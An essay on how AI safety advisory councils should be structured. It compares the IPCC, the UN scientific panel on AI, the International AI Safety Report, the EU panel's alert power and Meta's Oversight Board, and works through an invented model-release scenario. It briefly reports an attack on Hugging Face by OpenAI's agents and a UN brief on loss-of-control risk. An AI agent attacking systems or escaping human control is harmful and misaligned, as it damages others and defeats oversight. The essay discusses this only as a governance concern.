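The best evidence about size comes from comparing how one principal treated large and small bodies at the same time, or how different principals ran similar ones. The homeland security department dismissed all its committees at once, whatever their size. Biden's science council was larger than either of Trump's and started work sooner. Both comparisons suggest that size mattered little, although neither shows that it never matters. A body of 22 may have been easier to dismiss because it had never become very useful, perhaps partly because of its size.

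These nine cases cannot show how often large councils lose out to small groups. They attracted attention because something notable happened to them, while a council of thirty that sends its minister a useful report each year seldom makes the news. Suppose there were 200 AI councils in the world and ten of them lost their influence to a small group. Someone who studied those ten and two others would find displacement in ten of twelve cases, when the true rate was 5%. To estimate the real rate, a researcher would have to list every AI council created in a given period, record each one's initial size, and find out what became of all of them, including the ones nobody wrote about.

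## What keeps a large advisory body consequential?

Councils that have lasted or that hold a real power show more about what makes a council succeed than those that closed or never met. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has advised governments since 1988. It has 195 member governments, which makes it nearly four times the size of the European Commission's 2018 expert group on AI, and by Parkinson's reasoning it should have become irrelevant long ago. Its survival alone proves little, since the Privy Council also survived after losing its influence. But governments still argue for days over single sentences in the IPCC's reports, which they would hardly do if the sentences did not matter.

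### How the climate panel divides its work

In the IPCC, one set of people decides what to study and another writes the reports. Governments, meeting as the plenary, agree the outline of each report, set the budget and elect the bureau. Three working groups then assess the research. One covers the physical science of climate, another the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and the third ways to reduce emissions. Each has its own co-chairs and a small technical staff.

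The bureau selects the authors from nominated experts. The physical science group had 234 authors for its 2021 report, divided among twelve chapters and an atlas, or about 18 to a team. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments review the drafts, but the experts remain responsible for weighing the evidence and writing the reports.

Each working group also writes a summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Delegates see each sentence on a screen, and any government may object to it. If they cannot agree, a smaller group works on the wording and brings it back to the full meeting. The authors are in the room and can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the much longer chapters without debating each sentence.

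This is slow. Oweke puts a full cycle of reports at six to seven years and says approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

### Why the climate panel needed a smaller committee

In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors kept it. When the mistake became widely known more than two years later, the IPCC was slow to respond. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

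The reviewers reported in August 2010 that the plenary made decisions at yearly sessions, and that the bureau met too seldom and had too narrow a role to deal with issues that arose between them. They therefore asked for an executive committee, elected by the plenary, that could act for it between sessions. It would include the chair, the working groups' co-chairs, the senior official of the secretariat and three independent members, some of them from outside climate science.

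Governments created the committee in 2011 but left out the independent members. It has about a dozen members, all already IPCC officers, and the heads of the secretariat and the technical staff attend as advisers. The committee handles urgent business, coordinates the working groups and oversees the response to possible errors. The plenary kept control of the budget, elections, report outlines and the approval of summaries, and the committee must report to it.

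Parkinson expected a small group to take power from a large one. Here the harm came from having no small group, because nobody had clear authority to answer for a mistake between sessions. The reform's weakness is that, without outsiders, the people who oversee the response to an error may be the same people who supervised the report containing it.

### Whether line-by-line approval dilutes the science

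The best-known complaint came from Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation. In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on reducing emissions. Stavins wrote afterwards that they had deleted almost 75% of the part he worked on, including nearly all the explanations and examples, because each passage made some government uncomfortable. One or two countries could get a sentence removed.

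Defenders reply that the full published chapters kept the deleted material, and that authors can block a false statement. They also value approval because a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary later as the opinion of some scientists.

The reply is convincing about falsehoods but much less so about omissions, because an author can stop a government from inserting an error but cannot make it accept a true sentence it dislikes. Most ministers will read only the summary, so they will miss anything left out of it, even if it appears in the full report. The search for consensus also removed the EU expert group's red lines, even though no government had a vote there.

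Governments could also comment on a text without changing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 states alongside an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups. The experts would write the annual report. The council could review it and add footnotes, so a minister reading it would see both the finding and the objection.

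### The UN's two AI bodies

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members. The main proposals in its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, included a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments. Although the body was large and short-lived, the General Assembly created both within a year of the report, in August 2025. Governments were already negotiating an agreement on digital technology while the body was working, so they might have done something similar without it.

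The UN General Assembly's resolution gave the new scientific panel 40 members but few procedures. According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, so the panel's officers had to work out its rules. The Assembly did require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Candidates also had to commit to participating substantially in meetings, drafting and reviewing, which rules out purely honorary members, at least on paper.

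The members took their seats in February 2026. On 3 March they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They had to report in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was to open in Geneva on 6 July.

The panel's members first met in person in the Spanish parliament on 22 April, according to La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counts one three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings in three months. At eight hours a day, the plenary would give each of the forty members 36 minutes to speak, compared with three minutes in a two-hour meeting. The panel could also set up working groups, and Ressa mentioned one when she presented the report. If the members had divided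 evenly among the report's seven subjects, each group would have had about six people.

The panel published the report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. Three staff of the United Nations University helped them, answering to the panel on content and to the university on administration. The report also credits nine "rapporteurs" from UN agencies but does not explain what they did.

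The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), drawing on a meeting of experts, warned that including more people reduces speed and clarity of purpose. The panel was faster than this would suggest, publishing less than five months after its appointment, although it was summarising existing research and called the result preliminary.

Clarity is harder to judge. Ressa described the text as "the minimum we all agree on", and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. According to the report's disclaimer, however, the text reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all forty members support a given sentence or only most of them do.

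Governments did not edit the report, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Bengio said at the launch that people experienced in such processes had advised the panel to keep science separate from policy, and he mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. The panel describes the evidence, and governments decide what to do about it at the Global Dialogue. This prevents governments from changing the text, but it also means that no government has committed to any of the findings.

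The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and it needs to because AI changes quickly. Ressa told reporters in July that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. By November, Anthropic had reported 74% for a model using tools. The panel's first brief, on that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came out on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) said that stopping the agents was no assurance that people could keep control of more capable ones.

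This was fast work for forty part-time members, and the EU group had reduced the same subject to a footnote seven years earlier. Working this fast may mean less checking. Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

Critics doubt that the panel's members and funders are independent enough of the AI industry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. One of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, said as a panel member on the day the brief came out that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer has an interest in how much people fear AI, but this does not prove that she was speaking for it. Ressa, who has no such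 employer, also criticised talk of killer robots at the same event.

Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but a week after the panel's preliminary report came out, the public still could not see individual declarations. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

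The UN panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth, but its report does not include the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel and on the EU's 2018 expert group.

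The argument intensified on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, such as recusal (keeping a member out of a discussion). But outsiders cannot check whether these safeguards were adequate without knowing what the interests are.

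Excluding everyone with industry ties would also shut out many of the people who know the most advanced models best, because companies employ them. United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific bodies draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. A panel that assesses a handful of companies will often find it hard to do both.

Another criticism is about members' influence within the panel. Tucker and colleagues observe that the report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, a critic sees Bengio's concern with existential risk even in the report's definition of AI. The experiments with groups of ten make it plausible that prominent members had extra influence,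 but forty experts may also have looked at the evidence and found these risks the most pressing. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and explain how it handles minority positions, which would help outsiders judge how much influence prominent members had.

### A report with one person in charge

The *International AI Safety Report* also draws on many countries but gives its chair, Bengio, the final say. It describes an expert panel that advises him, with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Members can have their dissent noted. Britain announced the report at the AI summit of November 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and early 2026.

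The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's technology department (DSIT), gives its chair "ultimate responsibility" for the text. He does not need the advisory body's agreement. According to Kahl, the chair also had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers.

Under this arrangement, an adviser who dislikes a sentence has to persuade the chair to change it and cannot block it by holding out. The report can therefore be blunter than one that forty people must sign. But its authority depends heavily on the chair's judgement and reputation. If the chair has a blind spot, thirty national advisers can point it out but cannot vote to correct it.

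The chair also had his own writers. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. As Kahl explains, the report needed researchers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. The government assessed possible conflicts of interest, but when a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment, a minister replied that the law only required it to confirm that one existed.

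Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI. The UN panel cites the Safety Report among its sources. A minister who sees the same warning from the report and both panels might take it for three separate confirmations, although the three share evidence and a leading member. The warning may well be right, but Condorcet's theorem assumes independent judgments, so it doesn't justify treating the three as separate confirmations.

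### The EU panel that can raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act gives a scientific panel of independent experts a power that the 2018 expert group never had. The panel may send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models. It can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. The alert must identify the model's provider and give the facts and reasons for the suspicion.

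The power belongs to the panel, so a worried member has to persuade colleagues. The Act leaves the detailed procedure to Commission rules. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commented on a draft of those rules in *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts*. It recommended a simple majority and at least one member from each of the 31 countries in the EU and the European Free Trade Association. On a panel of 60, one member from each country would give 31 votes, just enough for a majority.

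If alerts required unanimity, one sceptical member could block them. Allowing any member to send an alert alone would inform the Commission of dangers sooner but might also produce more weak alerts.

After an alert, the Commission "may" investigate, once it has informed a board of national representatives. It can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Act does not require the Commission to do any of this, or to explain publicly why it chose not to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company when the panel needs it for its work.

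It is unclear whether the panel has sent an alert yet. The Commission could only begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, so even an immediate alert would have had only four months to produce a result. The qualified alert is an unusually strong formal power, but there is no public record yet of how the Commission responds to one.

### Six conditions

The experience of these bodies suggests that six conditions help a large advisory body keep its influence. The evidence is limited because there are few such bodies and they differ in many ways.

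| Condition | Strength of the evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A task that needs breadth | Moderate | Wide membership brings in knowledge and acceptance, but does not protect a body from a hostile principal |
| Control of the final text | Moderate | Outside control has removed content, but so has the search for consensus |
| An executive that answers to the plenary | Moderate | The climate panel suffered without one, but it is a single case |
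| Its own staff and information | Moderate | Several bodies relied on staff, but nobody has isolated their effect |
| A fixed publication date | Strong for finishing, weak for influence | Bodies with a deadline reported, though sometimes with unfinished work |
| A principal with a duty to reply | Weak | The reasoning is good, but no large AI body has tested it |

**Breadth** is worth its drawbacks when a few people could not do the job. The UN panel reported that machine translation from or into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". Ten specialists in frontier models might not have thought to look for such errors. But a principal can ignore this reason for keeping a broad council. The American homeland security board was also broad, and a new administration still dismissed all its members.

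Control of the text seems to help most when members can also publish their disagreements. The EU's 2018 group controlled its text but still lost its red lines. The Safety Report allows members to publish their disagreements, but the UN panel's general disclaimer does not identify who disagreed or about what.

The third condition is **an executive that answers to the plenary**. The IPCC's executive committee meets this condition, since the plenary elects its members and hears their reports. Charles II's inner council did not, because it answered to the King, so the Privy Council could not call it to account.

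But the comparison favors the IPCC, because its plenary consists of the governments it advises, which also provide much of its money. A small committee cannot easily sideline them. In an ordinary council, the plenary consists of advisers who cannot withhold funding or pass laws, so an executive could escape their control more easily even under the same rules.

**Staff and information** let a body do what part-time members cannot, such as the model testing that Britain gave to a full-time taskforce. The UN panel is weak on both. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", and the panel depends on donations for the rest. Its task is to synthesise existing research, so it has no right to see unreleased models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in 2024 that a body insisting on peer-reviewed work excludes the most current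 information, which companies hold. The EU panel's right to request a company's documents partly solves this problem, although the Commission can refuse the request.

Staff who answer to the principal may do as much harm as good. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* lists the UN's digital technology office as one of three bodies that reviewed the candidates. That office now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want the panel more firmly separated from the office because the office has its own policies to promote. The panel has three drafters who answer to it, which is a useful start.

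A **fixed publication date** has the clearest effect. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to report before governments met in Geneva, and it did so with five days to spare. Its *Preliminary Report* page ties the next annual report to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. President Trump's science council, which waited 21 months for its first meeting, had no comparable date. But a deadline can be too short, as it was for the EU group's unfinished checklist, and it doesn't ensure that the principal reads the report.

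Only a duty to reply addresses the risk that governments will ignore a council's advice. The UN panel's co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments do not have to answer the panel, though Bengio said they asked many questions at the June 2026 session. When a reporter asked what would happen if governments ignored the panel, Ressa said, speaking for herself, that it would be up to citizens.

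Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to respond before Parliament to the yearly progress report of its Climate Change Committee, and to give reasons if it sets a different limit on emissions from the one the committee recommended. The committee has fewer than ten members, so it isn't evidence about large councils, but the duty falls on the government and would work the same way for forty advisers. Such a rule would have required the European Commission to explain why its 2020 White Paper left out most of its expert group's detailed proposals.

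## How should an AI safety advisory council be designed?

Even if a government had to reply to its council's advice, the council would still need rules about who writes that advice and who approves it. These rules affect how fast the council can respond and how easily someone could gain control of its advice for their own ends.

| Design | Who drafts | Who approves | How fast it can act | Easiest way to capture it |
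|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small council of 7 to 12 | One or two members | All members | A day or two | Choose the members, or win over four to seven of them |
| Large council with an elected executive committee | The executive or working groups | The executive if urgent, otherwise the plenary | Days for the executive, weeks or months for the plenary | Win over a few officers who stay for years |
| Large council with rotating panels | A panel of about five | The panel if urgent, otherwise the full council | Days if a panel is on call, about three months otherwise | Influence the staff or whoever assigns the panels |
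| Small expert committee beside a wider forum | The experts | The experts, the forum or both | Days or weeks for a short report, a year for a full one | Control who becomes an expert |

### A small council or an elected executive

A council of nine is the simplest to run. In a two-hour meeting, each member has about 13 minutes to speak, and everyone can work on the same draft. But a principal can easily choose nine people who agree with it. It may also keep its influence over them once they are appointed, because American advisers normally serve "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them, according to the eCFR. If the council usually splits five to four, replacing one member could reverse its advice. A council of nine may also have only one biologist, and then no other member can check what she says about biology.

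A large council can keep its breadth and elect a few members to handle urgent business. The AI Policy Lab (2025) suggested that the UN set up a similar body of 35 to 50 experts, with a chair, vice-chairs, a small secretariat and working groups that could change with the subject. Elected officers are available between meetings and already know the issues. But the same people answer every urgent question. In an executive of seven, four members can make a decision, and they are only a tenth of a forty-seat council.

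The officers may also write the rules meant to restrain them, as at the UN's AI panel. The EU's scientific panel on AI adopts its rules by a majority of all members, according to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). But the secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them, so its staff can block any rule that would limit them.

The EU panel's rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This lets a large group approve a text overnight, but it also counts members who missed the email as supporters.

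### Rotating panels at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its hardest decisions about whether to remove posts. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not, so it is partly advisory. It had 23 members in early 2023, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*.

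Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee selects the cases, and a majority of the full Board can overrule its choices. Staff assign each ordinary case at random to a panel of five, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. The panel deliberates in private, and every panellist must vote. Its draft decision includes any dissenting views. The whole Board reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing a case.

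The Oversight Board's procedure for general policy advice is closer to the work of an AI council. Under its *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), a panel of about five members studies the evidence, and one of them drafts an opinion. Every Board member can comment on the draft, in writing or at a meeting, before the full Board votes on it. This gives everyone a say without requiring them all to do the research, although members who didn't do it may simply trust those who did.

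In urgent cases, the Oversight Board's panel decides alone within 30 days, so three votes are enough. When the board announced this faster procedure in February 2023, it said it could publish a decision as soon as 48 hours after accepting a case, though it would have to do so without public comments and with only the information it had by then. Its first two urgent decisions, in December 2023, took 12 days.

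Random selection makes it hard for a lobbyist to know whom to approach, but it can produce a panel without the expertise it needs. If six members of a forty-seat council can interpret a technical safety test, a random panel of five has a 42% chance of including none of them. A council could reserve a seat on each panel for a specialist, as the Board does for a member from the region a case concerns. A panel may also misrepresent the council's views. If members split 24 to 16 on a question, the smaller side will hold a majority on about 31% of random panels, which is a strong reason for the full council to review anything that isn't urgent.

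Rotation also gives the permanent staff more influence, because they filter the cases, take notes and can help with drafting. Urgent cases lack the protection of random selection because the co-chairs assign the panel, and the full Board doesn't vote on them either.

The Board has had some influence on Meta's policy. It has made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has implemented 75% of them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, though this count gives a small change of wording the same weight as a major reform. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its American fact-checking programme, the Board did not criticise the decision until April. Good internal procedures also cannot protect a board from losing its only source of money. In spring 2026 Meta was considering whether to stop funding the Board, but in May it provided another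 $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, as CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reported.

### Experts beside a forum

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out the Oxford plan for a UN body. Its four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts, would meet every two weeks and report twice a year. They would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use for sustainable development. The expert committee, about the size of one working group, would meet monthly and combine the groups' findings into the annual report. The council of forty governments would meet three times a year to approve the choice of experts and the final report.

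The plan therefore needs roughly 75 to 100 experts. Members of the main committee could not work for industry or government, but each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. Separate councils for industry and civil society would give their opinions, and either could add a footnote to the annual report if all its members agreed.

The voting rules protect the experts' text better than the line-by-line approval that governments use for climate reports. Changing the wording would take two-thirds of the forty governments, or 27 votes. But approving the whole report would also take 27 votes, so 14 governments could withhold approval until the experts removed a passage. Requiring the experts to publish on a fixed date, with or without approval, would take away this leverage.

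The UN chose a simpler structure, and nobody has tried the full Oxford design. The March 2025 draft of the UN resolution had a forty-member advisory committee and a separate committee of twenty experts. By June, the draft provided for one panel of forty people serving in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2025).

The International AI Safety Report, with its chair, writers and national advisers, is the closest working example of a small drafting group alongside a wider one. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (International AI Safety Report, 2026). Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, the secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. A secretariat with this role can weaken an objection by merging it with a milder one. Publishing each comment beside the writers' reply would make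 this easy to detect.

### What American law allows a small group to do

A small group within an American advisory committee has to choose between privacy and direct access to officials. If it advises an agency directly, it loses its exemption from the open-meeting rules, which require seven days' public notice and detailed minutes, according to the eCFR.

These rules still allow closed meetings. The federal official responsible for the committee can ask the head of the agency to close all or part of a meeting, citing a specific exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act, such as those for classified information or confidential business information. The agency head must give written reasons, which the public can request. The committee must still keep minutes and publish a summary of its closed meetings at least once a year.

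An agency head can also shorten the seven days' notice in exceptional circumstances, if the published notice explains why. Members can start preparatory work before the meeting. An American subcommittee could therefore advise an agency within 72 hours, but only if the agency head cooperated, so an agency that did not want the advice could let the deadline pass.

### An invented example: one council, three tasks

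Suppose a government's forty-seat council has to recommend a threshold for acceptable risk, write a yearly risk assessment and give urgent advice on new AI models. On Monday morning, the technology minister asks the council whether a company should go ahead with a model release on Thursday.

The company and an outside laboratory each tested whether the model helps untrained people carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, using a harmless substitute. In each test, 5 of 50 volunteers succeeded with only a search engine. With the model, 6 of 50 succeeded in the company's test and 13 of 50 in the laboratory's. The company left its safety filters on, while the laboratory switched them off. Both reports are confidential.

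A year earlier, the council had recommended that no company release a model that at least doubles the success rate of untrained people, which puts the limit at 20% in this case. The company's figure is 12% and the laboratory's is 26%, so the advice depends on which test the council believes. A security specialist would ask how easily users could get around the filters. A statistician would point out that the company's test was so small that, even if the true rate were 20%, about one such test in ten would find six or fewer successes.

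A nine-member council or an elected executive of seven could give advice within 72 hours by reading both reports on Monday, questioning the testers on Tuesday and agreeing the advice on Wednesday. The full council would have much more trouble. The Oversight Board's bylaws normally require at least two days' notice for an online meeting, and the same rule here would leave only one day for discussion and drafting.

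Rotating panels would work only if the council had set them up before Monday. Eight panels of five could each be on call for one month in eight, though members with rare skills would have to serve more often. An expert committee that normally meets once a month would need to appoint a similar group, and in three days its wider forum could do little more than hear the result.

Suppose the panel on call votes four to one to advise delaying the release until an independent team repeats the test with more volunteers. The dissenting member would let a few vetted customers use the model in the meantime. The minister receives both opinions before Thursday morning.

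Nine people would struggle to write a broad yearly assessment. If it covered seven subjects, as the UN panel's first report did, most chapters would have one author and no second specialist to check them. An expert committee with working groups suits this task best, because the same people can follow a subject all year. Rotating panels are a poor choice, since a new panel might have to finish a chapter it didn't start.

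The council also needs to separate evidence from forecasts in its reports. In its brief on the attack on Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable.

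The full council should recommend the risk threshold after discussing it at small tables, because the threshold is partly a question of values and a random panel could easily reflect the minority's view. In the design with an expert committee and a forum, the forum should vote on the threshold.

Each member could write down the highest level of risk he or she would accept, and the council could report the middle answer and the full range, so members wouldn't have to agree on one level. If members always prefer levels closer to their own, no other level could beat the middle one in a majority vote between the two. The minister would also learn how many members wanted a stricter limit.

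| Task | Best choice | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice within 72 hours | A small council, an elected executive or a panel on call | The full council |
| Yearly assessment | An expert committee with working groups | A small council or rotating panels |
| Risk threshold | The full council or a wide forum | A panel or an expert committee alone |

A council with all three tasks should probably combine the designs. The full membership would set the threshold, standing working groups would write the assessment, and panels would take turns answering urgent questions. Rotation keeps a few officers from handling every emergency, though an elected executive could respond just as fast as a panel. No council has tested this combination. A government that wants only urgent advice should appoint nine people, which would cost less than appointing forty.

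### Rules that keep a small group answerable

The plenary should first write a charter defining what the small group may do. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) describes company AI committees whose charters define their scope, the decisions they may make and the questions they must pass upward. In the invented example, the charter could let a panel advise on one model at a time but not change the risk threshold. Such limits take time to apply, because people will argue about cases nobody foresaw. If the charter is too narrow, too many questions will go back to the plenary.

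The other members also need to hear promptly what the small group has done. The Oversight Board's committees send their minutes to every member. American committees have up to 90 days to certify theirs, and by then the model in the example could have been on sale for nearly three months. A council could require a report within a day of any urgent advice. This would make leaks more likely, since forty people would read the document instead of five. The council could reduce that risk by sending everyone only the conclusion, the votes and the main reasons, and keeping the test data in a secure room. The report should not attribute remarks to individuals, or panellists may stop thinking aloud.

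The plenary must be able to take its authority back, which Michels thought ordinary members could not do. On the Oversight Board, two-thirds of the members can vote to remove a co-chair, but the managers of the company that runs the Board must approve the removal. Those managers can also remove a co-chair without asking the members. In an AI council, only the members should be able to remove officers, and they should not need outside approval. If removal took two-thirds of the other members, a council of forty would need 26 votes. A lower threshold would make removal easier but could discourage officers from giving unpopular advice. Members also need a practical way to call a meeting for such a vote. Calling a special meeting of the Oversight Board takes either its lead co-chair or a majority of members, but an AI council could let any ten members call one.

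Sending a decision to a new panel is often better than removing a member, because it doesn't require accusing anyone of misconduct. A majority of the Oversight Board can do this with an ordinary draft. It delays the decision, since the new panel has to go through the evidence again. A council with a 72-hour deadline would not have time for a second panel before giving its advice, so the plenary would have to correct the advice afterwards.

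Rotation keeps temporary jobs from becoming permanent. The Oversight Board expects all members to serve on committees from time to time, and its rulebook gives the leading role on each panel to whoever has waited longest. But newcomers need time to learn the work and depend more on the staff while they do. Replacing two members of a five-member panel at a time would leave three who know the work.

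Published dissent shows the principal the views that a vote hides. Under the Oxford plan, reports would include all credible positions. Writing these up takes time, and members may choose their words for the public instead of for each other. The Oversight Board publishes dissent without naming the panellists, for their safety. Anonymity makes it easier to speak frankly, but readers cannot tell whether a lone dissenter was the panel's only virologist or had a financial interest in the outcome.

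Finally, emergency powers should expire. A panel's authority to speak for the council could end when it answers the minister's question, and its advice could lapse after 14 days unless the plenary confirmed it. This would be stricter than the Oversight Board's process, which has no full vote on urgent decisions. The plenary would have to hold a meeting, and the company would be left uncertain for two weeks. The rules must also define what a lapse means. If a panel advised delaying a release and the plenary failed to meet, the company should not be able to treat the lapse as permission to release.

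### Whether AI safety is too fast and too secret for a large council

Some people will object that a company can release a model before a forty-member council can meet. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* makes a similar argument about companies that set up many AI committees. If each committee meets monthly or quarterly and any of them can object, even a modest project may wait for months. Responsibility is also spread so widely that each committee assumes another has checked the details.

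The objection is right that the plenary is too slow for urgent advice. The Oversight Board needed 12 days for its first urgent decisions, even though small panels made them. The UN panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face attack also took far longer than 72 hours. A large council should therefore never have to approve urgent advice in advance. It can still set the threshold beforehand and review the advice afterwards, since neither task has to be done within 72 hours. This also avoids the chain of approvals that the Stanford article criticises, because only one panel answers the minister.

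Secrecy is a harder problem, although a large council can still do confidential work. The Department of Homeland Security exempted its 22-member AI board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing "the sensitive nature of the subject matter" (Federal Register, 2024). But the exemption also removed the Act's guarantees of notice, minutes and public access, so outsiders had less chance to learn whether the members deliberated. Closing a particular meeting, with written reasons, would restrict public scrutiny less than exempting the whole council.

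A panel can examine secret test results for the council, and the other members can see them later. This works if most results need to stay secret for only a few weeks or months. If they have to stay secret for years, the full council can't judge whether the panel interpreted them correctly. The government should then appoint a small council whose members all have security clearance, instead of keeping 35 other members who approve conclusions they can't check.

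### Whether a small group of experts has enough legitimacy

A small council can have a balanced membership, which answers the objection that five or nine specialists have no right to advise on a risk that everyone will bear. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* describes balance as choosing from people whom a subject directly affects, people with an interest in it and people qualified to advise on it. Nine seats are enough to include some of each. Larger councils also face objections, and critics still question the independence of the UN's forty experts.

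The objection is weak when the question is whether a test was large enough, since adding representatives would not improve the statistics. It is much stronger when the question is how much risk to accept, because the people who would bear that risk may have different priorities from those who study it. A small group that sets and applies its own risk threshold is making a political choice, even if its report uses only technical language.

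Morse and colleagues try to give experts legitimacy by having elected governments approve both their appointment and their report. This helps, but it also gives governments two chances to influence the science. A national council could let its full membership approve the experts and the threshold, but not the experts' findings. If the threshold and the findings are in separate documents, a minister who rejects the advice will have to explain whether she doubts the evidence or is willing to accept more risk.
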